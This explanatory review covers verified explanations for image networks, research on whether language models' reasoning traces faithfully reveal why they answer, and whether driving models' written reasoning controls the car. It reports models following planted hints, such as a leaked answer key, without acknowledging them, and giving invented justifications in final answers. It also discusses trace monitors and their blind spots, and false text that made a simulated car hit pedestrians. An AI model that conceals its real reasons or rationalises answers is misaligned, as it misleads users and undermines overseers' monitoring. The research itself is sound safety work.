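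*Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2026) uses a verifier to sort an image's pixels into three groups. The verifier has proved that changing all the "invariant" pixels at once, each by up to a set amount, cannot change the network's answer as long as the other pixels stay the same. For each "counterfactual" pixel, it has found a change to that pixel and the invariant ones that alters the answer. The remaining pixels are "unknown" because the verifier ran out of time.

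Earlier methods struggled to scale beyond networks with tens of activations, the units that apply a function such as ReLU. The largest network in this study has about 230,000 activations and 17 million weights. It classifies small images and was trained to resist small changes to them. On handwritten digits of 784 pixels, with changes of up to 0.25 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, the older kind of verified explanation took about four hours per image. It contained an average of 452 pixels, all included because the verifier had run out of time. The new kind took about 74 minutes and found an average of 207 counterfactual pixels and 249 unknown ones, leaving about 327 proven invariant. These averages come from only three images.

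Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods*, focus on the most dangerous mistake a network could make. For example, mistaking a stop sign for a 60 km/h sign is much worse than mistaking it for a "no passing" sign. Their method ranks the pixels by how strongly they could push the network from "stop" towards "60". It then searches for the longest run of pixels from the top of that ranking for which it can prove that "60" cannot score as high as "stop", even if all of those pixels change by a set amount. The proof holds only if the other pixels stay the same, and its basic version doesn't rule out a third sign scoring higher than both.

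A certifier can check these guarantees about a network's behavior without relying on anyone's interpretation of a picture, but they cover only small changes to the pixels of one image. If a pedestrian in a dark coat takes one step in front of a white van, many pixels may change by much more than 0.25, so a proof about the original image would not cover the new one.

Guarantees are possible for much larger networks if they are about the saliency map instead of the network's answer. Tiny changes to a photograph can alter the map a great deal without changing the answer. To prevent this, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025) add random noise to the photograph many times and draw a new map each time (*Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*). They certify a pixel as important if it is among the most important in a large enough share of the maps, and as unimportant if it is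 outside that group often enough. They leave all other pixels uncertified.

A certified pixel keeps its label, with high statistical confidence, under any change to the photograph smaller than a calculated limit. The limit depends on the amount of noise and the required share of maps. For example, with noise of standard deviation 0.25 and a required share of 75%, it is about 0.17. A change of that size could alter one colour value by 0.17 or, spread evenly, every value in a 224 by 224 pixel colour photograph by only about 0.0004.

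Anani and colleagues applied this certification to 12 attribution methods and five networks trained on ImageNet, including the 152-layer convolutional network ResNet-152. The certificate guarantees that a map is stable, but not that it is faithful to the network. For example, a program that ignored the network and always highlighted the centre of the photograph would have every pixel certified. They measure faithfulness separately with a deletion test.

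## Whether a language model's written reasoning shows why it answered

A reasoning trace can affect a language model's answer, because the model writes the trace first and then uses it to compute what comes next. A saliency map, by contrast, has no effect on the network it describes.

Language models produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. They choose each token by processing the question and everything they have written so far. If the reasoning trace contains "c = 13", later steps can use the 13 without recalculating it, and changing the 13 to 16 may change the answer.

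A reasoning trace need not include every cause of the answer. The network still processes the question when it writes the answer, and much of its computation between one token and the next never appears as text. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a right triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm. A model can use Pythagoras's theorem to find the third side, 13 cm, and add the sides to get a perimeter of 30 cm. If the question includes the false line "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm", the model may copy the 32 into its last step without mentioning where it came from.

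Researchers test traces in two main ways. They plant something in the question and check whether the trace mentions it, or they alter the trace and check whether the answer changes.

### Planting a hint

Turpin and colleagues used the first method in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). In one version, the correct answer to every worked example in the prompt was in the same position, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose that option for a new question. The pattern was never mentioned in their traces, which contained arguments from the subject matter instead, even when the answer was wrong. Barez and colleagues report an effect of up to 36%, but describe it once as a drop in accuracy and once as the share of answers that changed.

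As the forum post *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* explains, if the question could affect the answer only through what the trace says, a feature of the question that no trace mentions should not change the answer. If it does, the trace leaves out part of the explanation. The feature may affect the answer without going through the trace, or it may lead the model to write arguments for one option without mentioning the feature.

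In *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), researchers at Anthropic, which makes Claude, ran a similar test with six kinds of hint on newer models trained to write long traces. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that when a hint had influenced a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time.

Young extended the test to 12 open-weight models, meaning models whose weights anyone can download. The procedure was:

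1. Give the model a multiple-choice question without a hint and record its answer.
2. Ask the question again with a hint that points to a wrong option.
3. Keep the case only if the model switches to that option.
4. Check whether the trace acknowledges the hint.

Young used 498 questions. Of these, 300 came from MMLU, which covers 57 academic subjects, and 198 came from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The study had six kinds of hint and took 41,832 runs. One hint was a statement that a Stanford professor believed the answer was, for example, C. Another was a claim that someone had obtained the answer from the answer key without authorisation.

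The five kinds of hint that added text to the question changed the answer in 10,276 cases. In 69.7% of these cases, another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, classified the trace as acknowledging the hint as a reason for the answer. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size explained very little of the difference.

DeepSeek-R1's rate was 74.8%, almost twice the Anthropic figure. Young suggests that the hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed, and that the judge used a broader definition of acknowledgement. Some of the switches may also have happened by chance, since Young ran each question only once without a hint.

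A planted sentence is also easier for a model to mention than most of the influences a certifier worries about. For example, a network may have learned from its training pictures that trucks are usually on dirt tracks, even though the question doesn't say so. A model that always acknowledged the professor could still leave out an influence like this.

### How the judge changes the result

Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, compared three automatic classifiers, each with its own criterion for what counts as acknowledging a hint, on the same 10,276 traces. The first searched for 38 word patterns, such as "the professor suggested". The second ran the same search and sent any trace without a match to a panel of three language models. The third used Claude Sonnet 4 to judge, for every trace, whether the hint had served as a reason for the answer.

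The three classifiers gave faithfulness rates of 74.4%, 82.6% and 69.7%. The first figure is doubtful, because Young's own breakdown by type of hint implies about 82%. The other two are consistent with their breakdowns, which show where they disagree:

| What the hint says | Cases | Word search, then panel | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| An expert believes the answer is C | 2,034 | 97.3% | 53.9% |
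| The model chose C in an earlier conversation | 650 | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| Data attached to the question gives C as the answer | 1,531 | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects C | 2,829 | 80.6% | 77.7% |
| Unauthorised access to the answer key revealed C | 3,232 | 88.4% | 79.4% |

For the expert hints, the word search and panel classified 883 traces as faithful that Claude classified as unfaithful, and only two the other way round. The panel had the same instructions as Claude, to check whether the trace depended on the hint. But it received only the traces that the word search had not already accepted, so the two together rarely applied this stricter test.

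Suppose a trace begins "the professor thinks it's C, but I should check", continues with a page of chemistry and ends at C. The word search finds the mention of the professor and counts the trace as faithful. A strict judge may count it as unfaithful because it presents the chemistry as the reason for the answer. The mention might be enough for an operator, who can take it as a reason to check the answer. An investigator needs to know whether the professor's opinion or the chemistry determined the answer, which neither classifier can establish because both read only the text.

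The choice of classifier also changes which model ranks first. Qwen3.5-27B came first with the word search and panel (98.9%) but seventh with Claude (68.3%), while OLMo-3.1-32B rose from ninth to third. A developer could therefore improve its ranking by choosing a different judge. Young recommends reporting a range of results from several classifiers and publishing the exact instructions given to any language model used as a judge. Young's two papers also describe the 39% figure for DeepSeek-R1 differently, once as covering all the hints and once as covering only those that appeal to an expert.

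### What the user sees

Many people who use a language model see only its final answer. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), Young examined 10,506 cases in which the same 12 models had chosen the hinted wrong option, and searched the trace and the answer separately for words connected with the hint. The words appeared only in the trace in 55.4% of cases, in both the trace and the answer in 32.4%, in neither in 11.8%, and only in the answer in 0.5%.

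One question asked what share of Americans think free media are very important, and it came with a hint that a stolen answer key gave B. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, referred to the hint in its trace but answered only "B". DeepSeek-R1's answer to the same question stated that it had taken B from the hint.

The 55.4% should not be read as a rate of concealment, because the prompt told the models to select exactly one option, and a one-letter answer has no room for reasons. GPT-OSS-120B followed the hint about the grader in 452 cases, and in 447 of them its trace discussed the hint while its answer gave only a letter. The search words also included "source", "evaluation" and "consistent", which are common in ordinary reasoning. A trace of several thousand tokens is much more likely than a short answer to contain them by chance.

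A few individual cases are more worrying than the average. In another question, about people with diabetes, the hint favoured the option that mineral deposits are less likely to build up on their urinary catheters. DeepSeek-R1 wrote in its trace that high blood sugar promotes bacterial growth, which supported a different option. It nevertheless chose the hinted option and explained in its answer that diabetic patients produce more dilute urine, with fewer minerals to form deposits. This argument is medically plausible, but Young found nothing like it in the trace, and a doctor who saw only the answer could not have known that.

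An accident investigator would want the raw trace as well as the answer, but companies sometimes release only a summary of the trace. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, warn that summarising can remove doubts and changes of mind and make the reasoning look more coherent than it was.

### Cutting and corrupting the trace

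Researchers use hint tests to look for causes of an answer that are missing from the trace. To find out whether the steps in the trace affect the answer, they have to change those steps, as Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) did in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. Most of their experiments used a model with 175 billion weights that is now several generations old, but later studies still use their methods.

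In one example from Lanham and colleagues, 30% of a fictional population own at least one TV, and 24% of those owners have at least four. The model had to work out what share of the whole population has at least four. Its original trace multiplied the two figures and got 7.2%, the correct option. Lanham and colleagues then changed the 24% in the trace to 20% and let the model continue. It calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose the closest one, 4.67%. The model used the altered figure even though the correct one was still in the question.

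They also cut traces short after each sentence and asked the model to answer immediately. The table shows the share of answers that changed for four of the eight tasks, averaged over the points where they cut the trace or inserted a mistake.

| Task | Changed after a cut | Changed after a mistake | Accuracy without a trace | Accuracy with a trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra word problems (AQuA) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
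| Logic questions (LogiQA) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| Academic subjects (MMLU) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68% | 71% |
| Easier school science (ARC Easy) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

The model's answers depended heavily on its traces for algebra and hardly at all for easy science questions, which it usually got right without a trace. On the logic questions, the traces changed many answers but barely improved accuracy.

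A reasoning trace that doesn't affect the answer may still be accurate, as Lanham and colleagues point out. Someone who has memorized that 7 × 8 is 56 can still correctly explain why. But if the answer was settled before the trace began, there is less reason to trust the trace as a record of how the model reached it.

Lanham and colleagues also replaced traces with rows of dots. The dots did not improve accuracy, so the benefit of a trace did not come simply from more time to compute. When they reworded the traces instead, accuracy barely changed, which means the benefit did not depend on the exact phrasing either.

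They also found that larger models often relied less on their traces. On seven of the eight tasks, writing a trace changed the answer more often for a model with 13 billion weights than for the model with 175 billion. They suggest that getting faithful reasoning may require choosing a less capable model. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (2024) questions whether a result from one family of models applies to others. A stronger model also gets more questions right before writing a trace, so it has fewer answers to correct. A low rate of changed answers can therefore be a sign of ability as well as of a trace that has little effect.

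*Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) looks for the point where a trace stops affecting the answer by corrupting single steps in problems about syntax, logic and arithmetic. According to Young, it found that steps have less and less influence beyond a point 70% to 85% of the way through the trace. Investigators should therefore be wary of assuming that the last lines of a trace decided the answer.

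A trace can pass one kind of test and fail the other. In the made-up chemistry example, deleting the page of chemistry might well change the answer, which would show that the answer depends on it. The trace would still be misleading if the model had written that page only because a professor favoured C.

### When the answer comes before the reasoning

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, tracked when a model's final answer became predictable as its trace grew. They studied DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B with three methods:

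- A probe, which is a small classifier, predicted the final answer from the numbers inside the network.
- A forced answer cut the trace short and made the model choose at once.
- A monitor, the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the trace so far and reported which answer it had reached, if any.

If the probe can predict the answer long before the monitor can find it in the text, the trace does not show how far the decision has progressed. Boppana and colleagues call such reasoning performative. For a question about the term "New World Order", the probe gave DeepSeek-R1's eventual answer more than 90% confidence from the start. The model then wrote that it needed to recall the term, and went through all four options three times.

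Reasoning of this kind was common on MLLU, where many questions mainly test recall. GPQA Diamond requires longer chains of inference, and the probe and the monitor improved at more similar rates on it. Boppana and colleagues measured the average difference between the rates at which the two became more accurate, with zero meaning that they improved at the same rate. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA Diamond. For GPT-OSS-120B, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so the monitor still lagged noticeably behind the probe on the harder questions.

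Some of the lag may come from the monitor's instructions, which were to give no answer when the text was insufficient. An early prediction also doesn't prove that the rest of the trace is useless. On a question about the programming language Python, the probe's first prediction was an answer that was right for Python 2. At step 38 the trace brought up how Python 3 differs, and both the trace and the probe's prediction changed to another answer.

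Changes of direction like this one seem to be a rough sign that the model was uncertain about the question. Traces in which the probe was at least 90% confident throughout contained 0.020 reconsiderations, sudden realisations or reversals per step, compared with 0.045 in the other traces. Changes of direction are less useful for working out when the model changed its answer, because Boppana and colleagues found no consistent match in timing.

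### An explanation or a scratchpad

Barez and colleagues conclude that traces are "neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretability". For a trace to be faithful, they require that its steps be sound, that the answer depend on those steps, and that the trace include the relevant causes. One can test the second condition by replacing a step with its opposite. If the answer stays the same, that step was not a reason for it.

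A reasoning trace sometimes fails to show how a model reached its answer, even when the answer is right. In one pattern Barez and colleagues describe, the model calculates a triangle's third side as 16 cm in its trace and later uses the correct value, 13 cm, without mentioning the change. Following the written steps would give a different perimeter from the model's answer, so the model must have corrected the error by some computation outside the text.

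They also imagine a self-driving car whose vision system classifies a cyclist as a static sign, while its trace reports no obstacles ahead. Engineers who believed the trace would look for a failure to detect anything, when the real fault was in the classification. (Whether a trace controls what such a car does is a further question.)

Barez and colleagues are partly concerned about how other researchers present reasoning traces. They estimate that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using traces treated them as a way to interpret the model. The share was 38% among papers on medical AI (16 of 42) and 63% among papers on autonomous systems (17 of 27). They would keep traces for communication, but want researchers to check them against what happens inside the network before relying on them as explanations.

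*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a trace can be faithful without mentioning the hint. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, treats the trace as a scratchpad. If a model can't do a task without written steps, those steps have to appear somewhere in the trace, and a reader may be able to spot them.

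Earlier hint tests mostly used clues that a model could use with little or no reasoning, such as "the answer is A". METR wrote 131 clues of varying difficulty. One gave the answer as the number of characters in a line of Latin-style text plus 4,002, so the model had to count 54 characters to get the answer, 4,056. METR paired the clues with mathematics problems that the models had failed in all ten attempts without help. The answers were whole numbers instead of multiple-choice options, so a lucky guess was unlikely. A correct answer therefore meant the model had almost certainly used the clue.

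METR examined 21,272 runs in which the clue was too complex for the model to use without a reasoning trace. Only three runs had a trace that plausibly neither showed the main steps nor mentioned the clue, and METR thinks it may have mislabeled those three.

This result depends on a relaxed definition of faithfulness. Suppose the clue is "7 + 8 * 2", and the model writes that a dream suggested multiplying 8 by 2, then adds 7 and gets 23. The trace is false about where the calculation came from, so it fails a strict test, but it passes METR's relaxed test because it shows every major step. That might be enough for someone checking whether a model is using information it shouldn't have, but it would not be enough for an investigator who needs to know where the information came from.

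METR also asked another language model, OpenAI's o3, to detect clue use from the problem, the trace and the answer, without seeing the clue. It correctly identified 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and 96.2% of those that did not. It still detected about 99% of clue use when the clue was simple enough for the model being tested to use without writing anything down.

These are very good results, but the false alarms could be a problem in practice. If one run in a thousand used a clue, the detector would flag about 38 runs that hadn't used one for every run that had. METR also had to write what it calls an unnatural prompt, because the models otherwise ignored many of the clues. It used mathematics problems, where a trace that reaches a difficult answer without the necessary working looks suspicious, but the trace for a bad medical recommendation might have no such gap.

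### How training can change traces

Korbak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, share METR's interest in reading traces but call the opportunity "fragile". Young summarises their warning that training that rewards only the final answer puts no direct pressure on the trace to stay readable or faithful. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero this way, without first showing it examples of good reasoning, and its traces mixed languages and were hard to read.

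According to Young, the Anthropic researchers found that when training made a model use hints more often to earn rewards, it mentioned them in its reasoning traces less than 2% of the time.

Greater ability may have a similar effect even if nobody trains on the traces. METR's strongest result applies to tasks that a particular model cannot do without written steps, and a more capable model will have fewer such tasks. In the DeepSeek family, Boppana and colleagues could generally predict the answer at the start of the trace more accurately for larger models than for smaller ones. METR's figures come from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen 3 235B, so a developer would need to repeat the tests to know whether they hold for a newer model.

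### Why faithfulness and monitorability need separate tests

METR's detector did well on traces that failed a strict test of faithfulness, so a trace can be useful to a monitor without accurately recording the model's reasons. Monitorability is how well a reader of the trace can detect or predict a given behaviour, so it depends on the reader as well as the model. Li and colleagues argue that evidence of faithfulness does not establish monitorability, or vice versa, and present two case studies.

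Li and colleagues studied the model DeepSeek-14B as it examined computer code for security flaws. They found a pattern in the network's internal numbers associated with identifying a flaw. Removing this pattern changed the model's verdict in 15 of 59 cases, while removing random patterns changed it in 5 to 11. This is weak evidence that the network was using something related to the reasoning written in its trace.

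A jury of three OpenAI models then graded the analyses as correct, partially correct or incorrect. The jury had the code, the trace, the model's answer and a reference answer, but it matched only 42% of the human grades. Grading every analysis "correct" would have matched 53% of them. Across DeepSeek-14B and two larger models, the jury graded only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect.

One of the analyses the jury accepted claimed that a program would run out of reserved memory if a piece of text contained a null character, which marks the end of a string in C. The claim was wrong because the functions that measure and copy the text all stop at that character. Two human experts rejected the analysis.

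The failure was therefore at least partly the jury's, because more faithful traces would not have corrected its error about how strings work in C. The case is a weaker example of faithful reasoning that nobody could monitor, because Li and colleagues did not establish that the traces were faithful. They also accept that newer models would probably be better monitors.

The second study added hints to questions. DeepSeek-14B correctly chose pilgrimages in a history question about Pope Urban II and Jerusalem, but switched to the reconstruction of trade routes when the question said that a Stanford professor favoured that answer. Li and colleagues gave a monitor the questions, traces, final answers and correct answers for 22 cases, in half of which the hint had changed the model's answer. The monitor classified all 22 correctly.

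But comparing the answers would have worked just as well as reading the trace, because the final answer was the hinted option in every changed case and the correct one in every other case. Seven attempts to find a small part of the network responsible for the switch failed. In the cases Li and colleagues selected, 73% of the traces mentioned the professor, but that does not show whether those traces described the professor's influence accurately.

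Li and colleagues want anyone who makes a claim about traces to state which of three links they have tested: between the network and the trace, between the trace and the answer, or between the text and the monitor. In their example, a university checks whether an AI tutor gives in to false appeals to authority. Based on the second study, the university could use the monitor to flag swayed answers in similar cases, but it could not show students the trace as an account of how the tutor reached its answer. It could treat the answer as based on the written steps only provisionally, until someone cut or edited the traces to see whether the answers changed.

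## Whether a driving model's written reasoning controls the car

Some driving models, called vision-language-action models, take in camera images and write a sentence about the road before they choose a path. Researchers can edit that sentence, as Lanham and colleagues edited written arithmetic reasoning, and see whether the model chooses a different path.

### From images to a path

NVIDIA's model of this type is Alpamayo. As *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes it, the model works in three steps:

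1. An encoder converts images from several cameras into a form that a language model can process, along with the car's recent motion.
2. The language model writes what the car should do and why, such as "stop to yield to the pedestrian in the crosswalk".
3. A separate network, the decoder, draws the path. It outputs an acceleration and a curvature for each of 64 moments, ten per second.

NVIDIA presents the text as a working part of the system that also lets people monitor it. But the decoder receives the images as well as the text:

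*text = L(images)*

*path = D(images, text)*

Because the decoder has the images, it can produce a good path without using the language model's text. If the text says "stop for the pedestrian" and the car brakes, the decoder may have responded to the text, or it may have detected the pedestrian in the images itself. The text and the path agree in both cases. They can also disagree, for example if the language model misses the pedestrian and the decoder detects her.

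NVIDIA used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs, to make the text and the path more consistent, and reports that consistency improved by 37%. The decoder may have learned to follow the text, or the language model may have learned to describe what the decoder was going to do anyway, and an accident investigator would need to know which of these happened.

In ORION, a rival design, the text can affect the car's path only through a single "planning token", which is a list of numbers. The language model first answers three questions in writing, about the scene, the important objects and the right action. It then compresses everything it has processed into the token, and a separate planner generates the path from that (*ORION*, 2025).

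### Agreement without control

In *VLADriveBench*, a study for Uber, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested the driving models ORION and Alpamayo (versions R1 and 1.5). They built scenes in CARLA, a driving simulator, each with one thing that mattered: a pedestrian, a stopped car, a traffic light or a stop sign.

The researchers first measured how often the text agreed with the action. They had three language models label the action each text called for, then compared the labels with the car's next target speed. ORION's text and target speed agreed 74% to 100% of the time, depending on the scene and the distance. Alpamayo 1.5's agreed only 13% of the time when it was 10 to 20 metres from a stopped car in its lane. Some of this disagreement arose because the Alpamayo models braked early and were already crawling while their text still called for slowing down.

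However, ORION described the road poorly. With a pedestrian in the lane, it mentioned things that weren't there 50% to 72% of the time, compared with 17% to 21% for the Alpamayo models. It also contradicted itself in 14.3% of the 126 texts the researchers checked by hand.

To test whether the text controlled the path, Nguyen and colleagues replaced it with text of their own and kept the images the same. As a control, they reinserted each model's original text by the same method, which changed the path by less than two millimetres.

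For ORION, the researchers took a text the model had written just before braking and inserted it at every step of a drive along an empty city street. The predicted path, measured three seconds ahead, became 0.437 m shorter on average. Shuffling the words into nonsense still shortened the path by 0.429 m, and replacing the text with the word "depicts", repeated to the same length, shortened it by 0.846 m.

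The original text described a clear road and recommended keeping the same speed, so its meaning could not have explained the braking even before anyone shuffled the words. The number of words seems to matter more than their meaning. Three repetitions of "depicts" in each answer made the path 0.232 m longer, and 150 repetitions made it 3.716 m shorter.

The table shows what happened on the empty street when the inserted text did contain a clear instruction. A dash means the researchers did not give that model such a text.

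| Instruction in the inserted text | ORION's path, 3 s ahead | Alpamayo 1.5's path, 2 s ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Stop for a pedestrian | 0.187 m longer | 0.346 m shorter |
| Stop for a stationary car | – | 0.391 m shorter |
| Stop for a red light | 0.220 m longer | – |
| Accelerate | 0.172 m longer | 0.083 m longer |

Text telling ORION to stop for a red light made it drive faster. When the simulated car followed the paths ORION planned, it averaged 8.18 m/s with that text and 6.45 m/s with ORION's own text. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that ORION's text and actions usually agree because both respond to the same images, not because the planner acts on what the text means.

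### When the text does control the car

Alpamayo 1.5 responded to the meaning of the text. The small changes in the table add up as the car drives. After 5.9 seconds with the text about a stationary car, Alpamayo had travelled 20.1 m less than it did with its own text.

R1 moved in the same directions, but only by 4 to 7 cm. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the difference to reinforcement learning, which the R1 they tested had not received. They also say that 1.5 has a stronger language model and more training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause.

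They then put obstacles in the simulated road and inserted false text saying that the road was clear and the car should accelerate. Alpamayo 1.5 had stopped every time with its own text, but with the false text it hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four trials and a pedestrian in the middle of the lane in three out of four. The false text had no effect when the obstacle was a stopped car filling the lane. Nguyen and colleagues think the text can override what the cameras show only when the obstacle is visually minor.

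Four trials are too few to estimate how often this would happen. Four collisions out of four are compatible with a true rate as low as about 40%, and the difference between the kerb and the middle of the lane could easily be chance. The simulator is also unlike the real roads in Alpamayo's training data, and licensing restrictions kept Nguyen and colleagues from testing the model on those. Unfamiliar images probably made the model rely on the text more than it normally would, so the researchers treat the effect sizes as upper bounds. A false sentence at every step is also a harsher test than an occasional mistake.

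But Alpamayo 1.5's own text can also mislead it. On a simulated suburban road with no traffic, the model generated text about speed bumps and animals that did not exist, got stuck, and did not finish the route in any of its four attempts. When the researchers inserted the instruction to accelerate, it finished every time.

A driving model's written reasoning explains what the car does only if it controls the car, and in that case a mistake in the text can kill someone. Mistakes are harmless if the text does not control the car, but then even a sensible text does not explain why the car braked.

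Nguyen and colleagues suggest limiting the text's influence on safety-critical decisions. An engineer might, for instance, let the text make the car more cautious but never less, so a false "road is clear" would do no harm. But if the car braked despite that text, the text would not explain why, which is one of the things an investigator would most want to know.

### Alpamayo on real roads

Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, avoided the simulator problem by using 349 real driving events in the format Alpamayo was built for. They changed the decision in the model's text, for example from "nudge left" to "nudge right", and measured the average distance between the old path and the new one. They then subtracted the effect of a harmless paraphrase, because any change of wording can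 move the path a little. They also blanked out the cameras to give a sense of scale.

For Alpamayo 1.5, rewriting the decision in the model's written reasoning moved the path by 0.64 m more than a paraphrase did, while blanking the cameras moved it by 3.28 m. Across three ways of changing the decision, the effect was 14% to 19% as large as that of blanking the cameras. So the text influences the path on real roads too, but much less than the images do.

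Deleting the text had almost no effect, only 0.005 m more than paraphrasing it. Alpamayo 1.5 therefore seems able to plan much the same path without any text, yet wrong text can still pull it off course. This is awkward for safety, because the text adds a risk even though the model barely seems to need it.

Manalu and colleagues also tested ORION, on a different set of real scenes. Reversing its stated decision had no more effect than paraphrasing it, which fits the simulator results.

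When Alpamayo 1.5's text named a direction, the path ended on that side in only 71 of 155 scenes, about what a coin toss would give. For R1, it did so in 59 of 121. These figures may understate how often the text matched the driving, because direction was judged by where the path ended several seconds later. If a car nudges left around a parked truck on a road that bends right, its path will end on the right even though the text correctly said "left". AutoVLA, another driving model, matched its stated direction in 187 of 202 scenes, but its "left" and "right" paths typically ended about seven metres apart, so many of them were probably full turns, which are easier to score.

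Manalu and colleagues also erased from the images the object that the model had named as its reason. The new text never mentioned the erased object, which suggests that the text does depend on the camera images. The new path did not always match the manoeuvre described in the new text, though they don't report how often.

Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *CausalDriveBench*, got a different result for Alpamayo 1.5. When they inserted texts that called for incompatible manoeuvres, the path stayed the same every time. But they tried this on only one scene, and the images there may have been enough to determine the path, as they were with the stopped car in the simulator.

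### A fidelity score of 42.5%

Mayumu, Deng and Mukala (2026), in *Is VLA Reasoning Faithful?*, ran R1 three times on each of 100 recorded clips. They report an overall "reasoning fidelity" of 42.5% and conclude that nobody should rely on the model's text for safety assurance. The conclusion may be right, but the score is weak evidence for it.

The 42.5% is the average of two other scores, 35.3% for objects and 49.6% for actions. To get the object score, a program searched each text for keywords and compared the objects it found with labels of what was really there:

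*object score = objects both mentioned and present ÷ objects mentioned or relevant*

Suppose the car slows for the vehicle ahead while another car drives alongside and someone walks along the pavement. Alpamayo writes "slow down for the lead vehicle". This may fully and accurately explain why the car slowed, but it scores 1/3 because it names only one of three nearby objects. A text that listed all three would score 3/3 even if none of them had affected the car's path. The measure therefore rewards a full description of the scene, whether or not it is faithful.

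The same problem affects the claim that the model "missed" pedestrians in 94 runs. Mayumu and colleagues counted anyone within 30 m in front of or behind the car and 15 m to either side. The text did not mention these people, but many may have been irrelevant to what the car should do, and the decoder may have accounted for them anyway.

The action score is more relevant because it compares the text with the predicted path. In 37.9% of the cases where the car would stop according to the text, the path did not meet the criterion for a stop. A certifier should worry about that figure, although the criterion required the car to be almost stationary by the end of the roughly six-second path. A car that had just begun to slow for a distant junction would not meet it.

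Other parts of Mayumu and colleagues' scoring are harder to follow. They describe 53.3% of the 300 runs (about 160) as having low consistency between text and path, but count only 78 mismatches. They also report that R1 always carried out a "nudge" as stated, whereas Manalu and colleagues found that the same model's stated directions were no better than chance. The two studies used different tests, and neither seems well suited to small sideways movements.

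In a separate experiment, Mayumu and colleagues blurred the front camera images and covered 10% of the picture. Of the 265 valid runs, 38 (14.3%) produced a different path with exactly the same text. They call these silent failures because someone monitoring the text would not notice the change. This is a concern if the car no longer brakes, but a path can also shift by half a metre for the same stated reason, in which case the text should not change.

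The text and the path both changed in another 221 runs (83.4%), which Mayumu and colleagues classify as faithful. But they found that R1 gave inconsistent explanations for 88 of the 100 clips when they changed only the random seed. Unless the blurred and original runs used the same seed, many of the 221 texts might have changed without any blurring.

Mayumu and colleagues also propose a mathematical criterion. They say that a perfectly faithful model satisfies

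*I(text; path | scene) ≈ 0*

where *I* is mutual information, the amount that knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. In words, once you know the scene, reading the text should tell you nothing more about the path.

This criterion cannot show that the text controls the path. A model that always writes "the road is clear", whatever the cameras show, passes because its text gives zero information about the path, even though the text has no influence on the path. Suppose another model comes up behind a cyclist, writes "wait" half the time and "pass" half the time, and then always does what it wrote. Its text completely controls the path, but the model fails because the text gives one bit of information about which path it will take.

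### Removing the text, then the cameras

Song, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *More Than Meets the Eye?*, trained models with different information and compared them. They built DriveMind, a dataset of about 50,000 moments from real drives. Each moment includes camera images, the car's speed, recent positions and route, and a written explanation of what the human driver did next. GPT-4.1 wrote the explanations after seeing the driver's actual path, and people checked about a tenth of them.

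The table shows results for four versions of one model, Qwen2.5-VL, in simulations where other traffic did not react to the car.

| What the model used | Driving score at 3 s (out of 100) | Collision rate within 3 s |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 92.38 | 2.15% |
| Everything except written reasoning | 92.60 | 2.55% |
| Only speed, past positions and route | 92.54 | 2.45% |
| Only cameras and written reasoning | 79.19 | 6.58% |

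A model without camera input or written reasoning drove as well as one with both. Song and colleagues infer that the models mostly continue the car's existing motion and that the reasoning is a by-product of training.

The result may reflect the test as much as the models. If a car that cannot see scores the same as one that can, the test must contain few situations where seeing matters, at least within three seconds. It would then be unlikely to show whether reasoning matters in those situations either. Manalu and colleagues also object that comparing separately trained models does not establish whether a particular model's path depends on its text.

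Song and colleagues have more direct evidence. They left the images unchanged but altered the car's recorded past positions so that it seemed to have come from the right instead of the left. The model reversed its planned manoeuvre. In such cases it often wrote a correct argument for turning left and then planned a path to the right.

They also measured the model's attention, the weight it gives to each part of its input, while it produced the path. In the final layer, 27% went to the speed, positions and route, 19% to the written reasoning and less than 2% to the images. They describe reasoning and planning as almost entirely disconnected, which seems too strong when the written reasoning got nearly a fifth of the attention. Attention is also not a reliable measure of influence.

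### Training the text to match

Giving a driving model better reasoning to imitate may not be enough to make that reasoning control its decisions. *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026) studied driving models that reason about what would happen if things were different. Hiding a relevant object changed the models' decisions about as much as hiding an irrelevant one, whereas people changed theirs only when the relevant object was hidden.

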